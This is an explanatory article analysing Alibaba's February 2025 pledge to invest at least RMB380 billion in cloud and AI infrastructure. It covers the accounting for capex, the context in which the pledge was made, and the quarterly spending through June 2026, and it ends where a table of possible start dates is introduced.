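# Alibaba's three-year, $53 billion plan for cloud and AI infrastructure

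## Alibaba's cloud business before 2025 and how its spending is counted

Alibaba Group is a Chinese e-commerce company that also runs the largest public cloud business in China. In February 2025 it pledged to invest at least 380 billion yuan (RMB380 billion, or about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

Alibaba, founded in 1999, makes most of its money from online shopping. Its Taobao and Tmall marketplaces charge merchants fees, mainly for advertising and as commissions on sales. It also owns delivery services, overseas marketplaces such as AliExpress and Lazada, and logistics, mapping, film and health businesses. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives revenue for the year to March 2024 as RMB490.1 billion for the Chinese e-commerce businesses and RMB106.4 billion for the cloud business. Their profits were RMB187.0 billion and RMB6.1 billion, measured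 as adjusted EBITA, which excludes interest, taxes, amortisation and certain other items but subtracts depreciation on servers and buildings.

A cloud company owns computers in large data centres and rents them out over the internet, so a bank or a games studio can run its software without buying machines. The biggest cloud companies are called hyperscalers, and the best-known American ones are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Alibaba first built its cloud technology to handle the load from its own shops, payments and deliveries. According to Alibaba, the market-research firm IDC ranked it first in China's public cloud by 2025 revenue, and Gartner, another such firm, ranked it fourth in the world for renting out basic computing power and storage.

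Alibaba's chip-design subsidiary, T-Head, designs the Zhenwu line of AI processors. Since mid-2026 Alibaba has reported T-Head and the cloud business as one segment. Alibaba also develops Qwen, a family of large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that it unveiled in April 2023. Outside customers pay to use Qwen through the cloud, and Alibaba's own apps run on it too. The same data centres therefore serve both, but only the customers bring in money from outside the group.

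### Why the buying comes before the selling

Customers of Alibaba's public cloud pay by usage or by subscription, and either way they expect servers to be available when they need them. A cloud company must install servers before it can sell time on them, and it can't sell unused time later. Finding a site, securing electricity, putting up a building and waiting for chips can take a year or more, so the company has to guess demand well ahead. It has to turn customers away if it guesses too low, while guessing too high leaves it with equipment that loses value and earns little.

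AI processors are usually the most expensive part of an AI data centre. Most are GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once, as AI models require. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, occupies processors for as long as people use the model. Servers built around general-purpose chips (CPUs) prepare data, run databases and handle the cloud's other work. Fast networking equipment links the GPUs, since processors that share a training job constantly exchange results and a slow link would leave them idle. The data centre also needs storage, cooling, and main and backup power. Because the electricity supply limits how many processors a site can run, the industry often measures data centres in gigawatts of power rather than floor space.

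Alibaba's balance sheet gives a rough idea of the mix, but only for the whole group, including offices and warehouses. The property and equipment the group held at the end of March 2025 had cost RMB331.8 billion. Of that, RMB157.3 billion was for computer equipment and software, and RMB104.6 billion was for buildings and other property. Another RMB54.8 billion was construction in progress, which is money already spent on premises that were not yet ready for use.

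### How the accounts record it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as servers, chips and buildings. Alibaba's capex covers three kinds of spending: computers and data centres for the cloud and for its own websites and apps; infrastructure for logistics and direct retail; and land, corporate campuses and offices. Group capex therefore includes somewhat more than spending on cloud and AI.

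A company deducts capex from its profit over the years it expects to use the asset, rather than all at once when it pays. The yearly deduction is called depreciation. Alibaba deducts an equal amount each year and assumes the asset will be worth nothing at the end. It expects computer equipment and software to last three to five years, and buildings and other property ten to fifty.

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus capex and a few small adjustments. It turns negative when the company spends more than it takes in. Alibaba's version doesn't subtract spending on land and construction for office campuses. It also excludes deposits that merchants make to compensate buyers, because Alibaba may not spend them on anything else.

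A hypothetical example shows how much the two measures can differ. A cloud company pays RMB1 million in cash for a server and depreciates it over five years. Customers pay RMB350,000 a year to use it, and electricity and upkeep cost RMB100,000 a year. The example ignores tax and interest.

| RMB | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers | 350,000 | 350,000 | 1,750,000 |
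| Running costs | −100,000 | −100,000 | −500,000 |
| Purchase of the server (capex) | −1,000,000 | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−750,000** | **250,000** | **250,000** |
| Depreciation | −200,000 | −200,000 | −1,000,000 |
| **Profit** (customers' cash less running costs and depreciation) | **50,000** | **50,000** | **250,000** |

Over five years, the total profit equals the total change in cash. In the first year, however, the company reports a profit of RMB50,000 while its cash falls by RMB750,000. The server's payback period, the time it takes to earn back its price, is four years. The reported profit also depends on how long the company expects the server to last. If it assumes three years instead of five, depreciation rises to about RMB333,000 a year, and the same server shows a loss of about RMB83,000 in each of the first three years.

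If the company buys more servers every year than it did the year before, its free cash flow can stay negative for as long as the expansion lasts, even if each machine pays for itself. Meanwhile, its profit looks better than it will once depreciation catches up. Depreciation can lag far behind spending. In the quarter to June 2026, Alibaba (2026) reported capex of RMB67.7 billion, against RMB11.8 billion for depreciation and a few related charges.

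A cloud company can also lease a data centre, or put its own servers in someone else's building and pay for space, power and cooling, which is known as co-location. The rent is then a running cost and doesn't count as capex. Alibaba books co-location fees this way and reports no significant finance leases, which accountants treat as purchases because the tenant takes on nearly all the benefits and risks of owning. Its capex therefore excludes the cost of some of the capacity it uses. A company that rents more will report lower capex than one that builds, even if both run the same number of processors.

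Alibaba's fiscal year ends on 31 March and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2024 ran from April 2023 to March 2024. The February 2025 pledge therefore falls in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

### Slow growth and a cancelled spin-off

In March 2023 Alibaba announced that it would split into six groups, the largest reorganisation in its history. It planned to spin off the cloud group as a separate company with its own shares. Business Standard reported that analysts at the time thought the cloud business might be worth between $41 billion and $60 billion.

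Alibaba's leadership changed before the plan had progressed. In September 2023 Daniel Zhang, who had given up leading the whole group to concentrate on the cloud, abruptly left. Eddie Wu, one of Alibaba's co-founders, became chief executive of both the group and the cloud business, and another co-founder, Joseph Tsai, became chairman. Wu told staff that the company's two priorities would be "user first" and "AI-driven".

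The business Wu took over was barely growing. Cloud revenue in the quarter to September 2023 rose 2% from a year earlier, to $3.79 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Alibaba hits brakes on cloud spin off plans*. Alibaba dropped the spin-off when it reported those results on 16 November. Its New York shares fell 9.1% that day, a loss of more than $20 billion in market value.

Alibaba gave US export controls as the reason. The controls require a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the Biden administration had widened them in October 2023. In a statement that Fortune (2023) quoted, Alibaba warned that the new restrictions might harm its ability to offer cloud services and "to perform under existing contracts". A cloud company that has promised computing it has not yet installed may be unable to deliver if it cannot get the chips. Alibaba's wording in Retail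 TouchPoints shows that the wider rules also covered machinery for making semiconductors. That makes it harder to get round the ban by designing chips in China, since a firm like T-Head still needs a factory with the right machines to produce them.

Not everyone fully accepted the explanation. Analysts told The Straits Times that the cloud business had been slowing and losing market share for years, with some corporate customers moving to state-backed rivals. Li Chengdong, who heads the Beijing think tank Haitun, thought the best time for a listing had already passed. The dates give the sceptics some support, since the quarter of 2% growth ended on 30 September and the October rules cannot have caused it. The rules could still have made the shares harder to sell, because investors would have had to account for an uncertain chip supply as well as a weak business.

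As a further reason, Tsai told analysts the same day that AI required infrastructure on a very large scale and that the group now had to focus on funding it. The cloud business earned about RMB6 billion that year, so as a separate company it would have had to raise outside money for any large building programme. Within Alibaba, it could draw on an e-commerce business that earned about thirty times as much. Wu said on the same call that the group would sort its businesses into core and non-core, put long-term resources into the core ones, and either make the others profitable quickly or find other ways to realise their value.

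Cloud growth recovered during 2024, slowly at first. Alibaba (2024) reported cloud revenue of RMB26.5 billion for the quarter to June, up 6%. Public cloud revenue grew by more than 10%, so the rest of the business, which includes packaged hardware and software for individual clients, must have lowered the overall rate. For the fiscal year to March 2025, cloud revenue rose 11% to RMB118.0 billion. Alibaba was also releasing new models quickly, including the Qwen 2.5 series in September 2024, which was open source and free for anyone to download (Alibaba, 2024). The company can still earn money from free models when users rent its computers to run them.

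AI demand was the fastest-growing part of the cloud business, though from a small base. Alibaba has its own measure of cloud sales tied directly to AI, which it calls AI-related product revenue. According to Alibaba (2025), the March 2025 quarter was the seventh in a row in which this revenue at least doubled from a year earlier. The run therefore began in the September 2023 quarter, when total cloud revenue grew by 2%.

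The size of Alibaba's AI business in mid-2024 can only be estimated. AI-related product revenue was RMB12.4 billion in the quarter to June 2026. If it at least doubled in each of the two previous years, and if Alibaba kept the same definition, it was at most RMB3.1 billion in the quarter to June 2024, or under 12% of cloud revenue. On that estimate, close to nine-tenths of the cloud business was still ordinary computing when Alibaba (2024) told investors, with that quarter's results, that it would keep investing "particularly in AI infrastructure".

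## February 2025: what Alibaba pledged and how it compared with its past spending

On 20 February 2025, when Alibaba reported its December-quarter results, Eddie Wu told analysts that the company would invest more in cloud and AI infrastructure over the next three years than it had over the past decade. He did not give a figure, but on 24 February Alibaba said it would invest at least RMB380 billion.

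Spending had already been rising for about a year. In the quarter to March 2024, Alibaba reported an increase in capital expenditure (capex) and said most of it was for cloud infrastructure. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2024 Results* (2025) gives capex of RMB31.8 billion for the three months to December. *Alibaba Vows Investment in Cloud and AI Infrastructure* (Li, 2025) reports that this was 80% more than in the previous quarter and 260% more than a year earlier. Free cash flow fell 31% to RMB39.0 billion, mainly because of the cloud spending.

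### What Wu told analysts

In his prepared remarks (Alibaba, 2025), Wu listed three areas of AI investment for the next three years: infrastructure for AI and cloud computing; foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Qwen) and new applications built on them; and adding AI to existing businesses such as the shopping sites. Infrastructure was the only area where he compared planned spending with the past decade's.

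The RMB380 billion also covers only infrastructure, according to Chen in *Alibaba Sinks After CEO Says Chinese Firm Will Invest USD52 Billion*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, so research on Qwen is an additional expense. Alibaba spent RMB57.2 billion on product development across the whole group in fiscal 2025, which presumably includes most of the cost of developing models. Spending on the shopping sites and other existing businesses is harder to separate from the plan, because Wu promised them more computing power, and the servers that run an AI feature in Taobao may be in the same data centre as those that serve cloud customers.

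In MarketBeat's transcript, *Alibaba Group Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025), Alicia Yap of Citigroup asked Wu whether he could share a three-year budget. He answered that annual capex would be "more or less equal" across the three years but could vary by quarter, depending on when suppliers delivered and how long data centres took to set up. He expected the period to be the most concentrated period of cloud building in Alibaba's history. He said depreciation would reduce profit, but customers inside and outside the group would take up the new capacity quickly.

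Four days before Alibaba announced the plan, Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, pointed to the company's net cash (cash and similar investments minus debt) of RMB378.5 billion at the end of December. That almost matches the sum Alibaba pledged, though this may be a coincidence.

Wu's case for spending on this scale began with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he called the company's "first and foremost goal". He defined it as AI that can do 80% of what humans can do. He said wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so AGI could reshape or even replace half of global GDP. He also expected cloud networks to produce nearly all tokens (the fragments of text or other data that models generate), because they could do so most efficiently. A company with a large cloud network would then supply much of the world's machine intelligence.

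The argument is incomplete because the wages that AI might replace indicate how much work is at stake, but not how much a cloud company could charge for doing it. If many companies sell the same computing, prices fall and users keep most of the gain. Wu also gave no date for AGI, and Alibaba depreciates its servers over three to five years. The investment therefore has to pay off from demand within that time, whether or not AGI has arrived by then.

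### DeepSeek and the meeting with Xi

Two events in the preceding weeks had changed the mood around Chinese technology companies. In January the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a free, downloadable model that rivalled leading American ones. On 17 February President Xi Jinping praised the private sector at a rare meeting with business leaders, including Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma. Ma had kept a low profile since 2020, when the authorities stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and began a crackdown on the industry. AFP reported in *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment* (Fortune, 2025) that many observers saw the meeting as a show of support for big technology companies.

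Neither event can explain why Alibaba started building, since its capex had already jumped in the December quarter, before both. They may have affected the size of the pledge or the decision to announce it. Alibaba had spent years under regulatory pressure, so it had good reason to show, a week after the meeting, that it was investing heavily in China. That motive is a guess, and Alibaba gave only commercial and technological reasons.

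### One sentence in a filing

Alibaba made the formal pledge in a single sentence of a voluntary announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The company planned to put "at least RMB380 billion", which it converted to $53 billion, into cloud and AI infrastructure within three years, and it referred in general terms to innovation and its role as a global cloud provider.

The words "at least" make the sum a minimum that Alibaba could exceed. The rest of the filing is mostly legal disclaimers. Alibaba classed the plan as a forward-looking statement, which US law partly protects from lawsuits if events turn out differently. It also accepted no duty to update the plan unless the law required it. The pledge is therefore a statement of intent that shareholders could not easily enforce in court.

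At the end of March 2025, five weeks after the announcement, Alibaba had signed contracts for RMB45.3 billion of future capital spending, including spending on corporate campuses. This was only 12% of the pledged amount. Such a gap is normal for a three-year plan because companies order servers as they need them, but it also meant that Alibaba could have slowed its spending without breaking many contracts.

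The filing leaves several things open that anyone checking the pledge would need to know:

- **Dates.** Three years from the announcement end in February 2028. If Alibaba meant calendar years they end in December 2027, and if it meant its own fiscal years they end in March 2028. An even pace works out at about RMB32 billion a quarter, so counting one quarter more or less changes the result by roughly 8% of the total.
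- **Yearly amounts.** Wu's remark that annual capex would be about equal is the only guide, and he made it before Alibaba had announced a total.
- **What the money buys.** Alibaba gave no split between chips, other equipment and buildings. The split matters because US export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips but not of concrete or cooling equipment.
- **Where it goes.** Alibaba didn't divide the sum between China and other countries.
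- **Leases.** The filing has the word "invest", not "capital expenditure". On the call Wu and the analysts discussed the plan as capex, which would exclude the rent and co-location fees that Alibaba books as running costs. If Alibaba did count those fees, it could reach RMB380 billion while building less of its own.

AFP noted on the day of the announcement that Alibaba had not said how it would allocate the money. Alibaba later added little detail. More than a year after the announcement, it stated in its fiscal 2026 annual report that it had no other detailed plans for major capital assets beyond its disclosed commitments and its general intention to keep investing in cloud and AI.

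### One sum in yuan, several in dollars

Reports of the pledge all give the yuan sum as RMB380 billion, but their dollar amounts differ. They differed even on the first day, when Alibaba's filing gave $53 billion and RTHK's *Alibaba announces investment in AI, cloud computing* (2025), a story from Hong Kong's public broadcaster, gave $52.4 billion that same afternoon. The exchange rate cannot have moved that far in a few hours, so the two must have used different rates, and Alibaba rounded to the nearest billion.

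Later dollar figures are higher because the yuan rose against the dollar. The fiscal 2026 annual report uses a rate of about 6.90 yuan to the dollar, compared with 7.30 in the February 2025 results.

| Source of the rate | Yuan per dollar | RMB380 billion in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, December 2024 quarter results | 7.30 | $52.1 billion |
| RTHK, 24 February 2025 | 7.25 | $52.4 billion |
| Alibaba, filing of 24 February 2025 | about 7.17 | $53 billion |
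| Alibaba, fiscal 2026 annual report | 6.90 | $55.1 billion |
| Rate needed to reach $56 billion | 6.79 | $56 billion |

A report that puts the plan at $55 billion or $56 billion is therefore not evidence that Alibaba raised it. The stronger yuan does buy more equipment priced in dollars, about 5% more at 6.90 yuan to the dollar than at 7.25.

### Doubts about demand, and a fall in the shares

The early doubts came from analysts on the call, who questioned whether the new capacity would earn enough. Citing DeepSeek, Alex Yao of J.P. Morgan argued that if a good model is free, companies can no longer make much money from models and have to make it from the computing power that runs them. He then asked how far that computing power differed from a commodity, which buyers choose on price because every seller's version is much the same.

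Wu agreed with part of this. He said it was not yet clear how models would make money, and that the differences between rival models were shrinking, including those between free and paid ones. He thought this helped Alibaba, because every model needs a cloud to run on. He compared AI to electricity and the cloud to the power grid.

The comparison is only half an answer to Yao's question. More use of free models does increase demand for computing, but a Chinese company that wants to run DeepSeek's model can choose among several clouds or buy its own servers, while most places have a single power grid. Ronald Keung of Goldman Sachs asked Wu about margins, noting that Alibaba's cloud business had long trailed its global peers. The business had earned RMB3.1 billion on revenue of RMB31.7 billion in the quarter, a margin of about 10%. Wu replied, in Chinese, that fierce competition at home and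 the different nature of the Chinese market would probably keep margins there different from those of companies elsewhere, and that depreciation on the new equipment would also have some effect.

Wu was more confident about the volume of demand. He said that requests for inference had exploded since the Chinese New Year holiday, and that inference accounted for 60% to 70% of new demand. He expected this to bring in more customers from more industries, which would help margins. The holiday had begun on 29 January, so Wu was describing about three weeks of business. The longer record was better evidence, since AI-related product revenue had at least doubled year on year for six consecutive quarters. Keung had also asked how large that revenue had become, but Wu gave only growth rates.

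The plan depended on growth in cloud revenue. Chen calculated that RMB380 billion was nearly 12 times the cloud business's revenue in the latest quarter. If revenue had stayed at that level for the plan's 12 quarters, Alibaba would have invested about as much as the cloud business took in, before paying for staff, electricity or anything else.

Investors at first liked the outline of the plan, or at least the results that came with it. Alibaba's New York shares rose as much as 11% on 20 February, Fortune (2025) reported, and its Hong Kong shares gained 14% the next day. The shares were at three-year highs when Alibaba announced the sum. In the first New York session after the announcement, they closed 10.2% lower at $129.04. In Hong Kong on 25 February, they fell as much as 7.9% but were down 2.8% by early afternoon.

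It is unclear whether the plan's cost caused the shares to fall. The timing and Chen's headline both link the two, and investors may have liked the plan but not its cost. But Chen quoted no investor or analyst on the reason, and a share that has just climbed so steeply can drop because holders take their profits. The partial recovery in Hong Kong also suggests that investors had not settled on a view of the plan.

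### Was it more than ten years of spending?

Sources compare the pledge with three different measures of Alibaba's spending over the past decade. On the call, Wu compared the plan with earlier investment in cloud and AI infrastructure. In a press release on 24 February, Alibaba (2025) wrote that the sum "exceeds Alibaba's total AI and cloud spending over the past decade", though it left this claim out of the stock-exchange filing. Caixin Global's *Alibaba's $53 Billion Bet on an AI and Cloud Expansion Windfall* (2025) put the pledge above Alibaba's total capex over the decade, which would include warehouses and offices.

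Alibaba didn't publish the ten-year figure behind its claim, but group capex gives a rough check. In the table below, capex for the two latest years comes from the fiscal 2026 report, and the rest comes from Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report*. The last column compares each year with the pledge's yearly average of RMB126.7 billion.

| Fiscal year (to 31 March) | Group capex, RMB billion | Pledge's yearly average as a multiple |
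|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32.6 | 3.9 |
| 2021 | 41.5 | 3.1 |
| 2022 | 53.3 | 2.4 |
| 2024 | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 86.0 | 1.5 |

These five years total RMB245.4 billion, which is RMB134.6 billion less than the RMB380 billion pledge. Group capex over the full decade would equal the pledge if the other five years (fiscal 2016 to 2019, and 2023) averaged about RMB27 billion. The group spent more than that in every year in the table, so Caixin Global's version could easily be wrong.

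Alibaba's narrower claim is better supported, because it leaves out warehouses, campuses and offices. Barclays analysts quoted by Li put spending over the past ten years at almost 270 billion. Li gave no currency, but it must be yuan, since the analysts said the new $53 billion plan would be larger. The whole group's ten-year total could hardly be that low when five of those years come to RMB245.4 billion, so Barclays probably counted only part of the group's spending. If that part was cloud and AI, the pledge exceeds the past decade's spending on them by about RMB110 billion.

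So the claim is probably true as Alibaba worded it. But the past decade's total is easy to exceed, because the cloud business was far smaller ten years earlier and the early years add little. Recent years are a better comparison, though the result depends heavily on which year is used. The pledge looks like a fourfold increase over fiscal 2024, but capex that year was 40% below its level two years earlier. The increase over fiscal 2025 is about 50%. Free cash flow had already fallen 53% that year, to RMB73.9 billion, mainly because of spending on cloud infrastructure.

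The pledge most closely matched Alibaba's spending in the latest quarter it had reported at the time. Capex in the three months to December 2024 was RMB31.8 billion, which annualizes to RMB127.1 billion, almost exactly the pledge's yearly average. In effect, Alibaba was promising to spend for three years at the pace it had just reached. A single quarter is a weak basis for comparison, since a large delivery of servers can raise its total. Group capex also includes warehouses and offices, so spending on cloud and AI alone would still have had to rise somewhat above the December-quarter level to meet the pledge.

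## March 2025 to August 2026: the spending quarter by quarter

Alibaba's capex in fiscal 2026, its first full fiscal year after the pledge, was RMB126.1 billion, almost exactly the pledge's annual average of RMB126.7 billion. But quarterly capex was uneven. It jumped in the June 2025 quarter, fell in each of the next three, and then rose in the June 2026 quarter to two and a half times the previous quarter's level.

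The table shows the whole group's capital expenditure, as reported in Alibaba's quarterly results. The running total starts in April 2025 because that date is consistent with Alibaba's own count of its progress.

| Quarter | Capex, RMB billion | Change from previous quarter | Total since April 2025, RMB billion | Total as share of RMB380 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 24.6 | −23% | – | – |
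| April to June 2025 | 38.7 | +57% | 38.7 | 10% |
| July to September 2025 | 31.5 | −19% | 70.2 | 18% |
| October to December 2025 | 29.0 | −8% | 99.2 | 26% |
| January to March 2026 | 26.9 | −7% | 126.1 | 33% |
| April to June 2026 | 67.7 | +152% | 193.7 | 51% |

Spread evenly, the plan comes to RMB31.7 billion a quarter. Alibaba clearly exceeded that only in the two June quarters. The figures come from its cash flows, so capex rises when Alibaba pays for equipment, not when it places an order or switches a server on. If a large payment slips from late March to early April, it moves to the next quarter even though the building programme hasn't changed.

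### Less spending, more orders

Alibaba spent RMB24.6 billion in the quarter in which it made the pledge, 22% below the even pace. Its New York shares fell more than 8% after it reported those results. Dao Insights attributed the fall mainly to the drop in capex, saying that capex indicates how much the company is investing in AI and that this figure lagged behind the promise. If investors did reason that way, they judged too soon, because only the last five weeks of the quarter came after the announcement, too little time to order, receive and pay for much equipment.

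The next quarter's capex of RMB38.7 billion, which Alibaba reported in August 2025, looked more like the start of a building programme. Capex then fell three times, by 30% in total. In the December 2025 quarter, Alibaba spent 9% less than in the December 2024 quarter, which was before it made its pledge.

Cloud revenue grew 34% in the September quarter, 36% in the December quarter and 38% in the March quarter, so weak demand is an unlikely explanation. On the November 2025 earnings call, transcribed in MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q2 2026 Earnings Report* (2025), Gary Yu of Morgan Stanley asked Wu whether growth would keep accelerating, and what would drive it in a country without a big American-style AI company. Wu replied that demand was coming from every part of customers' businesses, from product development to manufacturing, and that Alibaba could not install new servers as fast as orders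 were growing.

A chief executive has an incentive to describe demand that way, but the revenue figures are consistent with it. Some of the demand came from Alibaba itself. In the September quarter, revenue from outside customers rose 29%, less than the 34% for the cloud business as a whole, so sales to Alibaba's own companies must have grown faster. By the March 2026 quarter, outside revenue was growing faster than internal sales, at 40%.

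Alibaba also had enough money for the plan. At the end of the September quarter, it held RMB573.9 billion in cash and other liquid investments, one and a half times the plan's total cost. However, free cash flow was negative that quarter, and Alibaba was spending heavily on quick commerce, its one-hour delivery business.

A shortage of equipment fits the evidence better, since it would both hold down capex and leave orders unfilled. US export controls had already limited which chips Alibaba could buy. Wu had warned in February 2025 that delivery cycles would make capex vary from quarter to quarter, and he later cited them as the main reason it did. But Alibaba did not publish a list of late deliveries or unfilled orders, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the decline came from suppliers and how much from its own decisions.

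The decline in capex also does not fully show how much computing Alibaba was adding. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) lists higher co-location fees, which the company linked to the growth of its cloud business, among the reasons its costs rose. Alibaba was therefore renting more space for its servers while its capex fell. It did not say how much the fees were, and rented space would not make up for missing servers.

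Spending on offices also makes the December quarter's figures harder to interpret. Alibaba leaves out spending on office campuses when it calculates free cash flow, so the amount it subtracts from operating cash flow roughly measures capex without them. That amount is close to total capex in most quarters, but in the December quarter it was only RMB24.7 billion, RMB4.3 billion less than capex. Changes in merchants' deposits also affect the calculation, but the most likely reason for such a large gap is a big payment for offices. If so, spending on everything else had already reached its low point in the December quarter and recovered slightly in the March quarter, to about RMB26.7 billion.

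### The jump to RMB67.7 billion

Alibaba's capex fell for three consecutive quarters after a high in the June 2025 quarter. In the June 2026 quarter, the company spent more than in the previous two quarters combined. KrASIA's *Alibaba’s cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill* describes the jump as a reversal of four quarters of moderating expenditure, although capex had fallen in only three.

Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) gives three causes for the 75% rise from a year earlier: fluctuations in procurement cycles, more CPU capacity for AI agents, and higher prices for a broad range of chip components. Alibaba did not say how much each contributed. On the call, Citigroup's Alicia Yap asked for the reasons and for a breakdown of capex by use, such as model training. The summary in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call with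 a Chinese translation, contains no breakdown.

Delivery timing could explain much of the dip and the later jump. If suppliers delivered late in each of the three weak quarters and then caught up all at once, the fair measure would be the average over the four quarters to June 2026. That average is RMB38.8 billion, almost the same as capex in the June 2025 quarter, which would mean that Alibaba's underlying spending had not grown for a year.

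That extreme case is probably not what happened, since deliveries are more likely to slip by one quarter than by three. Comparing half-years allows for a one-quarter slip. Alibaba spent RMB63.3 billion in the first half of 2025, RMB60.5 billion in the second half and RMB94.6 billion in the first half of 2026. The last figure is 49% higher than a year earlier, which suggests a real increase beyond the effect of bunched deliveries. The other two causes Alibaba gave also suggest a real increase, since neither involves timing.

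The CPU purchases reflect a change in what Alibaba expected customers to need. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching a database, running code and filling in a form. The model normally runs on GPUs, but much of the software an agent operates runs on ordinary processors. Wu told analysts that the growth of agents was raising demand for CPU computing, storage, databases and networking as well as for GPUs. The investment plan, which Alibaba had presented as a response to AI, was therefore also paying for more of the general-purpose servers the company had rented out for years.

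Alibaba wrote that it had bought the CPU capacity because of "anticipated" growth in the use of agents, so at least part of the June quarter's capex was for demand it expected but did not yet have. This is normal for a cloud company, but in November Wu had described orders already waiting for servers.

Higher component prices raise capex without adding computing capacity. If all prices had risen by a hypothetical 20%, RMB67.7 billion would have bought what RMB56.4 billion bought before. Alibaba pledged to spend a sum in yuan, so higher prices also bring it closer to RMB380 billion while leaving it with fewer machines than it might have expected. Estimates of its computing capacity based on the plan have to allow for this, but Alibaba has not published how much the prices it paid have risen.

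### What management said about the total

In March 2025, a month after Alibaba made the pledge, its chairman, Joseph Tsai, told an investment conference in Hong Kong that he could see the beginnings of a bubble in data-centre construction. He worried about developers who were raising money for data centres before they had customers for them, and he questioned the size of American spending plans.

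Tsai's warning was awkward for a company that had just announced the largest building programme in its history, but it did not contradict the plan. He objected to building without customers, and Alibaba justified its own investment by saying that demand exceeded its server capacity. By the same standard, Alibaba's plan makes sense as long as orders stay ahead of capacity.

At Alibaba's annual cloud conference in September 2025, Wu said the company would add to the RMB380 billion, without giving a new total. On the November call, according to Sun (2025) in TMTPost, Wu said the target might be "on the small side" and that Alibaba would not rule out a further increase if demand remained strong. He also dismissed concerns that the industry was overinvesting in AI infrastructure. Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies* reported from the same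 call that management planned to accelerate and even expand its AI spending, and to reduce its investment in quick commerce.

Alibaba had just reported a 19% fall in capex when Wu made these remarks, and it reported further declines for the next two quarters. Announcing the first of those two declines in March 2026, Toby Xu said that the growth of the AI and cloud businesses "gives us confidence to scale investments". Late equipment deliveries could explain the discrepancy, because management was describing its intentions and capex records payments. But until the August 2026 results, nothing in Alibaba's capex showed that the company was moving towards a larger total.

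Alibaba made its firmest statement on 13 May 2026, when it reported its results for the March quarter. The company said it would exceed the RMB380 billion but gave no details of a new target, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Wu told analysts that his first aim was to grow faster than the market and gain market share, and that "margin is still secondary". That helps to explain why he was willing to exceed the plan while group profits were under heavy pressure.

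When Alibaba promised on 13 May to exceed its pledge, it was not yet spending fast enough to do so. Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) gives capex of RMB26.9 billion for the quarter, the lowest in a year. At the fiscal 2026 pace, three years of spending would total RMB378 billion, slightly less than the pledge. But the June quarter was already six weeks old, and management presumably knew that large deliveries were on their way.

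A higher figure of RMB480 billion sometimes appears for the plan, but it does not come from any of these statements. Alibaba said in May 2026 that it would go beyond RMB380 billion, but in August it was still measuring its progress against that amount.

### The Zhenwu M890 launch and the old dollar figure

Alibaba launched the Zhenwu M890, T-Head's newest AI processor, on 20 May 2026, a week after it said it would exceed its $53 billion pledge. Mentions of the plan in connection with the launch could be mistaken for a second commitment or new money for chips.

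The $53 billion figure shows that this was the old pledge, because it is Alibaba's February 2025 conversion of RMB380 billion. At the exchange rate in The Standard's 13 May story, the same sum was worth almost $56 billion.

Some reports also wrongly stated that Alibaba had already spent more than the pledged RMB380 billion by the launch on 20 May. The whole group's capex from January 2025 to March 2026 was RMB150.7 billion, including the weeks before the pledge. To pass RMB380 billion by 20 May, Alibaba would have had to spend another RMB229 billion in seven weeks, more than three times what it spent in the entire June quarter. The mistake probably came from the 13 May statement, which was about how much Alibaba would spend by the end of the plan.

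The new chip matters to the plan because it gives Alibaba an in-house source of AI processors. In its December-quarter results, Alibaba said T-Head was improving the group's long-term supply of computing and already contributed "meaningfully" to its cloud infrastructure. In August 2026, Wu said he expected the supply of Zhenwu chips to keep rising in the second half of the year.

Using more in-house chips could also change how much computing Alibaba gets for a given amount of capex. The price of a processor bought from another company includes the seller's profit. When T-Head supplies one for Alibaba's own data centres, group accounts exclude any profit T-Head makes on the sale, leaving only the production cost. Most of the design cost counts as product development, which is outside capex. If its own chips are cheap enough to make, Alibaba could therefore install more computing for the same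 recorded spending, which would offset some of the rise in component prices.

### Reconciling RMB120 billion with RMB190 billion

Alibaba has given two running totals that seem hard to reconcile. In Alibaba's *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results* (2025), Xu said the company had put about RMB120 billion of capex into AI and cloud infrastructure over the past four quarters. In August 2026, Wu told analysts that Alibaba had invested RMB190 billion of the planned RMB380 billion by the end of June. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported his answer in *阿里集团CEO吴泳铭：到6月季度末 AI基建投入资金已达1900亿 CapEx预计三年之内回本* (2026), along with his claim that AI capex pays for itself within three years.

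Alibaba's capex in the nine months between the two figures was RMB123.6 billion. That is about RMB54 billion more than the RMB70 billion a reader would calculate by treating both figures as progress on the pledge.

The missing RMB54 billion was spent before the plan began. Xu's four quarters ran from October 2024 to September 2025, so they included the December 2024 quarter, when Alibaba spent RMB31.8 billion, and all of the March 2025 quarter, although Alibaba announced the plan eight weeks into it. If the plan started on the day of the announcement, about RMB47 billion of the capex in Xu's period came too early to count, assuming Alibaba spent evenly within the March quarter. If it started in April 2025, the amount is RMB56 billion. The missing amount falls between these two estimates.

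Xu accurately described the RMB120 billion as spending over the past four quarters, not as progress on the pledge. Comparing it with the full RMB380 billion wrongly suggests that Alibaba had completed almost a third of the plan by September 2025. If the plan began in April, the share was about 18%.

Alibaba had not specified when the plan started, but Wu's figure can help establish the date. The next table shows total group capex from four possible start dates to the end of June 2026, compared with RMB190 billion. The total from 24 February 2025 includes 36/90 of capex for the January–March quarter, because 36 of the quarter's 90 days remained.

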